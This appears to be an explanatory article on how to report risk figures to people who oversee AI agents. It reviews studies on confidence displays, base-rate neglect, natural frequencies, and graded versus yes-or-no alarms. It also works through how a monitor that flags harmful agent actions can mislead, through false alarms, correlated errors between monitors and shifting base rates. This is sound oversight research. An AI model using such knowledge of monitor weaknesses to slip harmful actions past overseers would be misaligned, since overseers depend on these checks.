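Rounding to whole percentages is too coarse for an overseer with a low threshold. It turns 0.4% into 0%, which suggests there is no risk, and it turns both 0.6% and 1.4% into 1%, although the overseer should accept the first action and check the second. One decimal place is enough to avoid both problems.

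### "2% of what?"

A percentage is a share of some group of cases, which statisticians call the *reference class*. If a report leaves it out, readers supply their own. Trevena and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells patients starting fluoxetine, an antidepressant, that there is a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. The doctor means that 30% to 50% of patients will have a problem, but some patients think they will have one in 30% to 50% of their sexual encounters.

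An agent that reports "2% chance of failure" before it moves a company's customer records to a new database leaves the same gap. The figure could refer to everything the agent does, or to database moves only, or to each step of this one. The last reading makes a great difference. If the move has 50 steps and each fails independently with a probability of 2%, the chance that at least one fails is

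1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

"Failure" is vague too, since it might mean an error message that the agent can recover from or the permanent loss of records.

Even when the overseer knows which reference class a percentage uses, that class may be the wrong one for the decision. Suppose 200 of an agent's 10,000 actions have failed, including 3 of its 50 database moves. Its failure rate is 2% overall and 6% for database moves. An overseer who checks any action with a failure risk above 5% would accept the next database move based on the first figure and check it based on the second. The narrower class is more relevant but provides less evidence, since 3 failures in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The agent could report both rates: "3 of my 50 database moves have failed. Across all my actions, the failure rate is 2%."

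A percentage can name the reference class just as well as a frequency can, though people often credit frequencies with making it clear because readers who see "2 in 100" will ask "100 what?" Trevena and colleagues consider "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" about as transparent as the version with "10 in 100 people". They warn against "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which leaves out both the group and the period.

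### AI confidence as a percentage or a frequency

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared number formats for showing an AI's confidence. The 50 participants were mostly students, and none had training in skin cancer diagnosis. They judged whether the moles in 15 images were benign or cancerous. For each image, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. They were not told whether they had been right. Three of the moles were cancerous, and the AI was correct on 12 images.

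Each participant saw one of four displays throughout. One showed only the AI's answer. Another added the model's raw confidence, for example "AI Confidence: 82". A third showed that confidence after a statistical correction to better match the model's real accuracy, which changed the 82 to 72. The fourth presented the corrected figure as a frequency. Participants read that "in 100 samples like this, AI would predict 72 to be benign", and that 51 of those 72 would in fact be benign.

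Participants got 53% of the images right on their own and 67% after seeing the AI's answers, while the AI got 80% right. They disagreed with the AI at first in 375 of 750 judgments, and switched to its answer in 200 of those. The table shows whether they switched more often when the AI was more confident, and how often they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI.

| Display | Switching rose with the AI's confidence | Switched to a wrong answer |
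|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | No | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | No | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Corrected percentage | No | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Frequency sentence | Yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Only the people who read the frequency sentence adjusted to the AI's confidence, yet they accepted wrong advice about as often as everyone else. The AI's confidence scores explain much of this. Its three wrong answers had raw confidences of 94, 82 and 64. On the image with a score of 64, nearly all participants made the same mistake as the AI before they saw its answer, so they had no correct answer to abandon. About 80 of the 86 chances to switch to a wrong answer therefore came from the other two images, where the AI's confidence was fairly high. One of these was a cancer that the AI classified as benign with a confidence of 94. The share of participants who classified it correctly fell from 86%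 before the advice to 46% afterwards.

Across all 15 images, if each correct answer from the AI is paired with each wrong one, the correct answer had the higher raw confidence in about 69% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A person who followed these scores closely would still have accepted some bad advice.

The frequency sentence did have another benefit when a participant and the AI had given the same answer and the final answer was wrong. The participant's confidence then fell by 2.5 points on average, whereas it rose by 13 with no confidence display and by 10 with the raw percentage. People who are less sure of a shared mistake may be more willing to check the answer again, although this experiment gave them no way to do so.

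### What a calibrated 72% means

The frequency sentence differs in meaning from the corrected percentage, although Cao and colleagues regard it as the same percentage in another form. When a calibrated model gives each of 100 images a 72% chance of being benign, about 72 of them are benign. The model labels an image as benign whenever that chance is above 50%, so it labels all 100 as benign. An accurate sentence would be "Of 100 images like this one, the AI would call all 100 benign, and 72 of them would be."

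In the experiment's version, the AI calls only 72 of the 100 benign. Cao and colleagues derived the numbers by multiplying 100 by 0.72 to get the images labelled benign, and by 0.72 again to get those that really are:

100 × 0.72 × 0.72 = 51.84.

This would be correct for an AI that picked its label at random, with a 72% chance of "benign". Such an AI would call 28 of every 100 images cancerous and be right on only 8 of those. It would label 60 of the 100 images correctly, compared with 72 for the real model.

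A reader who divides 51 by 72 gets 71%, which is close to the intended figure. A reader who doesn't may read the figure as 51 out of 100, barely better than chance. The sentence also suggests that the AI would label similar images inconsistently, which could make people trust it less.

Multiplying by the confidence twice also spreads the numbers out.

| Corrected confidence | Accurate frequency | Frequency by the experiment's formula |
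|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 36 of 60 |
| 72% | 72 of 100 | 51 of 72 |
| 85% | 85 of 100 | 72 of 85 |
| 95% | 95 of 100 | 90 of 95 |

From the first row to the last, the percentage rises by 35 points, while the final count in the experiment's version rises by 54, from 36 to 90. Participants may have responded to the AI's confidence because the numbers they saw varied more, rather than because frequencies are easier to understand. They didn't rate the sentence as easier to understand than the percentages. The sentence also named a reference class, "100 samples like this", whereas the other displays said only "AI Confidence" and a number, without a percent sign. Any of these differences could have produced the result.

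The experiment was also small, with about a dozen people per display. The 103 disagreements in the frequency group came from those people judging the same 15 images, so a few attentive participants could have created the pattern. Cao and colleagues tested each display separately and did not directly test whether the frequency group differed from the others in how closely it followed confidence. The contrast was large, so a real difference is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The evidence on wrong advice is weaker still, because even if every judgment were independent, 12 of 21 against 8 of 18 would be compatible with anything from a 19-point fall in over-reliance to a 44-point rise. The frequency sentence could therefore have helped or harmed people who received bad advice.

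Some other work is consistent with the main result. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment, people followed the confidence scores but didn't make better decisions. According to Cao and colleagues, those scores were also frequencies. Rechkemmer and Yin instead showed the confidence in each prediction as a percentage, and *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that they found it had little effect on trust. But these experiments also differed in their tasks and in what else people saw, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the format.

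A fair test would tell one group that "72% of answers like this are right" and another that "72 of 100 answers like this are right", with everything else the same. Some newer experiments instead test whether to show a number at all. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) has people decide whether a cell in an image is a blast, an immature blood cell, and shows them the AI's assessment as either a percentage or a bare category. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues gave people an AI's yes-or-no verdict on whether two photographs show the same face, with or without a similarity rating. Neither comparison shows whether a developer should write 72% or 72 in 100. Health research provides strong evidence that these two formats make a risk seem equally large, so any difference between them in AI reports is probably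 small.

### Stated accuracy and analogies

Developers often give a single accuracy figure for a whole system, such as "75% accurate". This is also a probability, but its reference class is everything the system does. Because the figure is the same for every case, it can help an overseer decide how often to accept the system's output, but it can't show them which outputs are wrong.

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people use the figure for that purpose. Its 281 participants decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation, and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. The AI was right on seven of the ten. One group saw only the AI's recommendations. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read that figure with an analogy, which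 said the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid.

| What participants saw | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 54% |
| Recommendation and stated accuracy | 55% |
| Recommendation, stated accuracy and analogy | 48% |

The stated accuracy did not significantly affect how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. In a pilot, 20 people working without the AI got only 43% of the loans right, so most participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

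The analogies caused a statistically significant drop in the accuracy of decisions. The reason is unclear, because people who saw an analogy did not agree with the AI significantly less often. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies reminded participants that the system could fail, which made relying on it feel riskier than relying on themselves. One participant also thought weather forecasts were usually wrong and judged the AI accordingly, and several knew nothing about French trains. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. In a follow-up, 248 people saw all three analogies in turn and relied on the AI to the same extent with each, although they knew far more about weather forecasts and the vaccine than about French trains.

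Earlier results on stated accuracy are mixed. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment on spotting deception in which stating any accuracy made people rely on the AI more, even 50%, which is no better than guessing. In a study by Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, described by He and colleagues, people predicted whether someone would want a second date. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% had no effect. At 90% or 95%, people agreed with the system in about 80% of cases, up from 75%, but the effect disappeared once they had seen how accurate the system was in practice.

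The participants in the loan experiment seem to have understood what 75% meant. Of the 57 who disliked the analogies, 14 said the percentage was enough on its own. He et al. think the problem is more likely that people overestimated their own skill. A person choosing between their own answer and the AI's has to compare two accuracies, and the display showed only the AI's. In the dating experiment, people relied on the system more after they saw its results alongside their own, which were generally worse. The loan display could have added that people working alone get about 43% of these cases right.

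An overseer who approves an agent's actions usually has no answer of their own to use in place of the agent's, so they have to compare the failure rate with their threshold for checking instead. "98% accurate" means a 2% failure rate, so an overseer with a 1% threshold who knows nothing else about the individual actions should check every one, even though the figure sounds like a reason to accept.

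## Error rates, base rates and what a warning means

Suppose a company runs a monitor, a separate program that reviews each action an AI agent proposes and flags the ones that look harmful. Its developer says that it "catches 90% of harmful actions". This figure is the hit rate, the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags. To judge a flagged action, an overseer needs the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, which can be far lower. An overseer who confuses the two might conclude that a flagged action is 90% likely to be harmful.

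To work it out, the overseer also needs the false-alarm rate and the *base rate*, which is how common harmful actions are among all the actions reviewed. Suppose these are 5% and 1%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines all three. In the formula, the vertical bar means "given":

P(harmful | flag) = P(flag | harmful) × P(harmful) / [P(flag | harmful) × P(harmful) + P(flag | harmless) × P(harmless)]

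= (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 imagined actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged actions, 90 are harmful, again about 15%. Most flags are false because there are 99 times as many harmless actions as harmful ones, so flagging even a small share of the harmless actions produces more false flags than true ones.

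A flag that is wrong 85% of the time can still be worth acting on. With the earlier 1% threshold, the overseer should check all 585 flagged actions and accept the others, where the risk is 10 in 9,415, or about 0.1%.

An overseer who thought the risk was 90% would also be right to check a flagged action, but might block it without checking. If blocking a good action loses 50 minutes, as in the earlier example, blocking all 585 flagged actions would lose 24,750 minutes, because 495 of them are good. Checking all 585 for 5 minutes each would take 2,925 minutes.

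Psychologists call this mistake *base-rate neglect*, and experts make it too. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) cites an older study of a breast cancer test with a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 9.6% and a base rate of 1%. The chance of cancer after a positive result is 7.8%, but 95 of 100 physicians estimated it at between 70% and 80%.

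Experts can also be confident in these wrong answers. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight such problems, stated in percentages, and asked how certain they were of each answer. On each problem, between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong. Correct answers earned points and wrong answers lost them, in proportion to the person's certainty. Physicians and students both averaged below zero, with no statistically significant difference between them. Specialists and senior physicians did better than residents, but the groups were small, with 19 and 11 people respectively.

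### Counts from one population

*Natural frequencies* are counts, like those in the table above, that all come from one imagined population. Someone who reads that the monitor flags 90 harmful and 495 harmless actions only has to add the two numbers and compare the first with the total. They can ignore the base rate, because the counts already reflect it.

Counts can mislead readers if each group has its own round total. "The monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful actions and 5 of 100 harmless ones" suggests that the two groups are the same size. A reader who adds 90 and 5 to get 95 flags will conclude that about 95% of flags are right.

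Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared the formats with 60 students in Salzburg, who each solved 15 problems in two versions. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students got 16% of the solutions right with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. Some versions gave the number of positive results and the number of people with both a positive result and the disease, which left less to calculate. In those versions, students got 28% right with probabilities and 50% with natural frequencies.

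In a second study, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage changed the wording from the chance that one woman tests positive to the percentage of women who do. This made no difference, so mentioning a group isn't enough if the figures are still percentages.

McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, describe a meta-analysis of 90 effects from 30 papers, which they published in full in 2017. On average, about 4% of people answered correctly when given probabilities, compared with 24% when given natural frequencies.

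Results vary widely around those averages. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports that medical students got 7% of answers right with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies. Outside medicine, *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports that managers got 20% right with percentages and 39% with natural frequencies.

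### Familiar counts or visible subsets

Researchers agree that natural frequencies help but disagree about why. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that people are good at reasoning with counts because experience comes in that form. They imagine a doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 patients, 10 of them with a disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient has the symptom, the doctor can judge the risk from the 8 and the 95 alone. On this view, human minds had no chance to adapt to percentages, which became common only in the nineteenth century.

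The rival explanation is that natural frequencies help because they show that one group is part of another. The reader can see that the 90 harmful actions are among the 585 flagged ones, and any format that made this equally clear should help just as much.

Natural frequencies are both familiar and clear about subsets, so a fair test has to separate these two properties. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) included a version with counts that did not come from a single population. With equally careful wording, 4% of people solved that version, compared with 23% for natural frequencies, so counts alone are not enough to produce the advantage. This is consistent with Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, who claimed an advantage only for counts from one population.

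Other experiments tried to show the subsets without using counts. Girotto and Gonzalez expressed a single patient's likelihood of showing a symptom, for example, as a number of "chances" out of 10, and people reasoned well. Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, object that "3 chances out of 10" is effectively a count. They cite a follow-up in which people who thought of the chances as counts did better than people who thought of them as probabilities, although both had read the same text. But nobody assigned people to a reading, so the better reasoners may simply have been more likely to think in counts.

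*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) describes an experiment that gives stronger support for visible subsets. Advanced medical students used tree diagrams that showed how all the groups fitted together. They solved 73% of the problems when the diagrams contained probabilities and 80% when they contained natural frequencies. The diagrams already included the numbers needed for the answer, so the students mainly had to find the right ones rather than calculate them. Still, people who know the subject can evidently do well without natural frequencies when they can see how the groups fit together.

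Natural frequencies are a safe choice for a risk report under either explanation. The dispute matters more if the report has to use percentages. If seeing the subsets helps readers, "5.85% of actions get a flag, including 0.9% that are harmful" should be easier to use than the hit rate and false-alarm rate, because both percentages are shares of all actions.

### Why most people still fail

Even with natural frequencies, about three-quarters of people in the meta-analysis got the answer wrong. People rarely fail because of the arithmetic. In one of Sirota and colleagues' seven experiments, 87% of 849 adults solved the calculation when it was presented as a bare sum, but 2% of those who read it as a medical problem in the usual wording did.

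Better wording raised the share of correct answers to 21%. The researchers put each number next to the group it described and introduced the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women" to hint that the two numbers should be added. They also reworded the question to match the order of the answer, "___ out of ___". Across the experiments, 1% to 4% of answers were correct when natural frequencies were presented in the usual wording, compared with 10% to 28% in the improved wording. The participants were adults from the general public, which may be why they did worse than the students in other experiments.

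Some people also lose the advantage of natural frequencies because they convert them back into probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked 180 students, most of them future mathematics teachers, to write out their calculations. Students converted the frequencies in about half of the problems that gave them, and only 9% of those solutions were correct, compared with 61% when students kept the counts. Students chose their own method, so the difference may partly reflect ability, but the group with the most mathematical training was no more likely than the others to work with counts. Weber and colleagues attribute the conversions to habit, since German schools teach this kind of problem mainly with probabilities.

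Training helps, at least for a while. In a trial by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, 231 South Korean medical students watched a 15-minute video that taught them either to draw a tree of natural frequencies or to use the conditional probability formula. They averaged 69% on four-option multiple-choice questions before the video. Afterwards the tree group scored 87% and the formula group 86%, and a month later the scores were 72% and 68%. Among students who had never studied the topic, the tree group scored 75% after a month and the formula group 59%. The trial's registration did not include that comparison, so it is weaker evidence. The multiple-choice format also makes these scores look better than those from experiments where people had to produce the number themselves.

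### Two flags on the same action

If a company runs two monitors, an overseer might want to know how much more likely an action is to be harmful when both flag it. Natural frequencies are less convenient here, because the reader has to turn counts into rates and apply them to other counts. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it flags 90% of the 90 harmful actions the first one flagged and 5% of the 495 harmless ones. That leaves 81 harmful actions and about 25 harmless ones, so an action with two flags is about 77% likely to be harmful.

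Odds make this simpler. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The *likelihood ratio* of a flag is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.90/0.05 = 18, and each flag multiplies the odds by it:

1 to 99 → 18 to 99 → 324 to 99.

The last odds again give 324/423, or about 77%.

*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared the two methods in a crossover trial, in which every participant used both. The 167 medical students and 162 psychology students worked out the risk of infection after one positive test and after two.

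| | Natural frequencies | Odds and likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Correct after two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Giving the information as odds doubled the share of students who answered correctly for two tests, but nearly nine in ten still got it wrong. With natural frequencies, the most common mistake after one test was to give the hit rate as the answer, and after two tests it was to repeat the answer for one. An overseer who reads "catches 90%" might make the first mistake. Students found odds harder to understand, but rated the same test as more accurate when it was described in odds.

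Software can do this multiplication and show the overseer the result, but only if its developer knows how far the two monitors' mistakes overlap. If both use the same language model, the second may flag many of the same harmless actions. Suppose the second monitor confirms 81 of the 90 true flags but also half of the 495 false ones. An action with two flags is then about 25% likely to be harmful, but the report would put the risk at 77% if the developer had assumed that the monitors' mistakes were independent.

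### A threat detector described in three ways

Most of these experiments ask people to calculate a predictive value. A system could calculate it for them, and Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested whether that leads to better decisions. In a simulated drone mission, 60 university students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while also reporting whether a person, the "threat", appeared in any of four photographs. The two tasks were on separate screens, and switching between them took half a second. An automatic detector called out "Danger" when it found a threat and otherwise stayed silent.

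Students did 50 ten-second trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a better one, in varying order, and 30% of trials contained a threat. The less reliable detector gave 13 correct alarms and 11 false ones. It was silent in the other 26 trials, 2 of which contained a threat.

Three groups of students each saw different figures for the detector's performance. One group saw its overall accuracy. Another saw its predictive values, meaning how often its alarms were correct and how often it was correct to stay silent. The third saw its hit rate and its *correct-rejection rate*, the share of threat-free trials in which it stayed silent. The students first learned how to calculate their own group's figures, which stayed on display during the task.

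The table shows the results for the less reliable detector. "Trusted silence" means that when the detector was silent, the student neither reported a threat nor looked at the photographs.

| Figures shown | Trusted silence | Correct about threats | Joystick score (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values: 54% for alarms, 92% for silence | 84% | 86% | 7.0 |
| Overall accuracy: 74% | 47% | 84% | 6.7 |
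| Hit rate 87%, correct-rejection rate 69% | 38% | 85% | 6.0 |

When the better detector gave no warning, students trusted it in 91%, 80% and 60% of cases, in the same order. The groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they detected threats or in how much they said they trusted the detector. But across both detectors, the students who saw hit and correct-rejection rates scored lower on the joystick task than either of the other groups, because they spent more time looking at photographs. The extra looking helped little, since even the less reliable detector missed only two threats in 50 trials.

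Some of these students may have read the 69% as the chance that silence was right, which was 92%. That can't be the whole explanation, because the better detector had an overall accuracy of 90% and a correct-rejection rate of 89%, so students who took either figure at face value should have trusted its silence about equally. Instead, the shares who trusted it were 80% and 60%, although Du and colleagues do not report this difference as significant.

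Nobody told the students who saw hit rates what the base rate was, so they could not have calculated a predictive value at the start even if they knew Bayes' rule. They could only estimate it from experience, since they learned after every trial whether they had been right. The experiment therefore shows that hit rates without a base rate are a poor guide, but not how people would do with all three figures or with natural frequencies instead of percentages.

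Du and colleagues also judge the students by a doubtful standard. They take a predictive value of 54% to mean that students should report a threat without looking after about 54% of alarms, and so conclude that students looked too often. But students can't tell from an alarm whether it is one of the correct 54%, so they have no reason to check some alarms and not others that look the same.

The scoring gives a better standard for judging when to check. A correct decision about a threat earned up to 5 points, with a deduction for slow reports. Checking when the system raised an alarm could prevent a false report in 11 of 24 cases, for an average gain of up to 2.3 points. Checking when it was silent could catch a missed threat in 2 of 26 cases, for an average gain of at most 0.4 points. Checking was therefore about six times as valuable after an alarm. The students who saw predictive values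 mostly behaved accordingly, as they trusted silence and reported a threat without checking after only 18% of alarms. The other groups reported without checking after about a third of alarms, but that difference was not statistically significant.

An overseer who approves an agent's actions alongside other work is in a similar position. Predictive values might not help them catch more harmful actions, but could reduce the time they spend on safe ones. Probably far fewer than 30% of the agent's actions are harmful, which would make a hit rate even more misleading. With a base rate of 1%, an alarm from Du and colleagues' less reliable detector would be right about 3% of the time, although the detector's hit rate would still be 87%.

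### What a system must know to report a predictive value

A developer can calculate a predictive value from the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate. Tests before release can measure the first two but often give little information about the third. A test set might contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions so that there are enough harmful ones to study. On such a set, 95% of the example monitor's flags would be right, compared with only 15% in use with a base rate of 1%.

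The other way is to have overseers check every flagged action and count how many are harmful. The harmful share is the predictive value, and calculating it this way doesn't require the hit rate. The report could then read "Last month the monitor flagged 585 actions, and 90 of them were harmful." This gives the overseer the predictive value as a natural frequency and shows what period it covers. The method works only if the checks are reliable and cover all the flags or a random sample of them. If overseers check only the flags that worry them, the recorded share will probably be too high.

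Finding out how safe the unflagged actions are takes more work, because nobody normally looks at them and someone has to check a random sample. To rule out a risk of 1% or more with 95% confidence, they would have to check about 300 unflagged actions and find none harmful, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. At 5 minutes each, that would take 25 hours.

### When the base rate shifts

A monitor's predictive value can become wrong if the base rate changes, even if the monitor hasn't. Hefter and colleagues cite an example from Germany's public health institute of a rapid covid test with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. A positive result is right 2% of the time when 5 people in 10,000 are infected, and 82% of the time when 1,000 in 10,000 are.

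The base rate of harmful actions could shift in the same way when a company updates its agent or gives it a new kind of work. This is what would happen to the example monitor if its hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed at 90% and 5%:

| Base rate | Risk if flagged | Risk if not flagged | What an overseer with a 1% threshold should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.9% | 0.005% | Accept everything |
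| 1% | 15% | 0.1% | Check flagged actions only |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% | Check everything |

The last row is the most dangerous case. An overseer who has learned that unflagged actions are safe would keep accepting them after the base rate reached about 9%, where their risk passes the threshold. Like an overall failure rate, a single predictive value can also mislead when base rates differ between types of action, for instance if 0.05% of an agent's file searches are harmful and 10% of its deletions are.

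A change in the number of flags is an early sign of a shift. Suppose the monitor used to flag 585 of every 10,000 actions and now flags 755. If its error rates are unchanged, the base rate has risen from 1% to 3%, and 36% of flags are now right instead of 15%. But the base rate may have stayed at 1% while the new work raised the monitor's false-alarm rate to 6.7%. That would also produce 755 flags, of which only 12% would be right. Checking a random 100 of the flagged actions should usually show which has happened, since about 36 would be harmful in the first case and about 12 in the second.

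## Yes-or-no alarms compared with graded alarms

A monitor that flags harmful actions typically gives each action a score and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. Harmful actions score higher on average, but the scores overlap, so a lower threshold catches more harmful actions and also flags more harmless ones. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′, a measure of how well the scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones. A monitor with one threshold gives a yes-or-no alarm, and a monitor with two or three gives a *graded alarm*, in which each level stands for a different likelihood of a real problem.

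Psychologists in Berlin have run several experiments comparing yes-or-no alarms with graded ones. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant. A detector with a d′ of 1.7 inspected 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The table sorts the containers into four bands by the detector's score, with counts calculated from the paper's predictive values.

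| Band | Containers | Faulty | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Amber | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Yellow | 34 | 6 | 18% |
| Green | 32 | 1 | 3% |

One group of students had a four-stage alarm that showed all four colours. A second group had a three-stage alarm, which merged amber and yellow into a single warning with a 29% chance of a fault. A third group had a yes-or-no alarm that turned red for everything above green, so 43% of its alarms were real. All three alarms used equally good detectors and raised 68 alerts each.

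### Why people ignore alarms

When most alarms are false, people start to respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured how this effect depends on an alarm system's predictive value, the share of its alarms that are real. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students used a yes-or-no alarm in a similar plant and could not check whether an alarm was real. In every condition, the detector caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the others. The researchers varied the predictive value from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty.

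In the second half of the experiment, students answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were real, and almost all when 70% or 90% were real. Of the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Another 16 answered some and ignored others.

These students knew how reliable the alarm was because they had practised on 100 containers with feedback and then seen the true figures. They also earned more points by ignoring a mostly false alarm, because a needless repair and a missed fault carried the same penalty. Students who answered some of the alarms did worse on average than if they had ignored them all, because they couldn't tell which ones were real.

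The effect was much smaller when Manzey and colleagues let students look at a container's data before deciding. This was true even when looking took more effort, although the workload from other tasks did make a difference. The result is encouraging for overseers of AI agents, who can often inspect what they are approving, but busy overseers may still stop looking.

### Three alarms with the same detector

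In the 2014 comparison of three alarms, students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a flagged container, which they couldn't inspect. They also did arithmetic for a second task. They lost 2 points for each needless repair or missed fault.

Students with the yes-or-no alarm answered 38 of the 68 alerts. With the three-stage alarm, they answered all 16 red alarms and 12 of the 52 warnings. With the four-stage alarm, they answered all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and 1 of the 34 yellow ones.

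The students couldn't tell real alerts from false ones of the same colour, so for each colour their answers should have been split between faulty and sound containers in proportion to the number of each. From this we can estimate how many errors of each kind to expect, and a d′ for student and alarm together.

| Alarm | Needless repairs | Faults missed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 22 | 14 | 0.6 |
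| Three-stage | 11 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Four-stage | 9 | 10 | 1.6 |

The yes-or-no group answered about half of the alerts more or less at random, which wasted most of the detector's ability to tell faulty containers from sound ones. The graded alarms let students use more of that ability.

Wiczorek and colleagues found that students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with a three-stage alarm than with a yes-or-no alarm, and fewer still with four stages. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. Misses did not differ significantly between the groups, but each group had about 15 students, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a drop in misses from 14 to 10.

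At an 18% fault rate, about 6 of the 33 yellow warnings that students ignored would have been for faulty containers, a fifth of all the faults in the plant. Ignoring the warnings was still the right choice under the experiment's scoring, because repairing all 33 containers would have meant about 27 needless repairs. Ignoring them would be a bad choice in a plant where a faulty container could injure someone.

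### Grading or a better threshold

The students who had the four-stage alarm mostly treated yellow like green and amber like red. This in effect turned the graded alarm into a yes-or-no alarm with a stricter threshold, and Wiczorek and colleagues recognised that the stricter threshold might explain the whole benefit.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this with 60 students in the same kind of plant. They compared the three earlier alarms with a strict yes-or-no alarm, whose only threshold lay between yellow and amber. The strict alarm led to significantly fewer misses, and a significantly higher d′ for student and alarm together, than each of the others. The four-stage alarm had a significantly higher d′ than the original yes-or-no alarm, but the three-stage alarm did not.

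The stricter alarm led to fewer misses because the students answered it every time. On the counts in the first table, it would stay silent for 7 faulty containers and the original alarm for only 1, but the students in the 2014 experiment ignored so many of the original alarms that they missed about 13 more faults. Answering every strict alarm would also cause 11 needless repairs and give a d′ of 1.7, the same as the detector's own.

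These results point to the threshold as the main cause. With equal penalties, a student should repair a container when the chance of a fault is above 50%. For amber warnings the chance is exactly 50%, so answering them makes no difference on average. A student who answered only red alarms would therefore make the minimum of 18 errors with either the three-stage or the four-stage alarm, as would one who followed the strict alarm. The fourth stage added no information that could lower this minimum, but it helped because students stopped answering warnings that were probably false.

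*The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) reported results that fit this explanation. Its 48 participants, who could only repair a container or leave it alone, made more correct decisions with four or five alarm stages than with three, but five stages were not significantly better than four.

The strict threshold was good for this plant only because both errors were equally harmful. Repairing the yellow containers as well would catch 6 more faults and cause 28 needless repairs, which is worthwhile if a missed fault is more than 28/6 ≈ 4.7 times as harmful as a needless repair. In the earlier example of a 5-minute check and a 500-minute failure, the ratio is 100, so that overseer should check even the green containers, where the risk is 3%.

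Zirk and colleagues doubt that many developers would choose a strict alarm, because developers could be held responsible for events it failed to flag. They suggest the four-stage alarm as a compromise. That alarm would protect the developer more than the plant. If the operator ignores yellow warnings, the same faulty containers get through, but there is now a record that the operator was warned.

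### When people can check for themselves

An earlier Berlin experiment with 60 students compared yes-or-no and three-stage alarms, and gave half of the students a button that revealed whether a container was faulty. The three-stage alarm led to fewer wrong decisions among students without the button, but those with the button made similarly few errors whichever alarm they had. Students who had the button checked 92% of the yes-or-no alarms, whereas those with the three-stage alarm checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the red alarms. The three-stage groups also did better on the second task, perhaps because they spent less time on alerts.

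Even that saving is uncertain. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found no benefit from graded alarms after making checking more burdensome.

Adding a middle level to a cockpit alert did not generally improve pilots' detection of possible collisions in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, by Wickens and Colcombe (2007). In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. The middle level made cursor tracking about 7% worse in the first experiment, and in the second it made detection less accurate when tracking was difficult.

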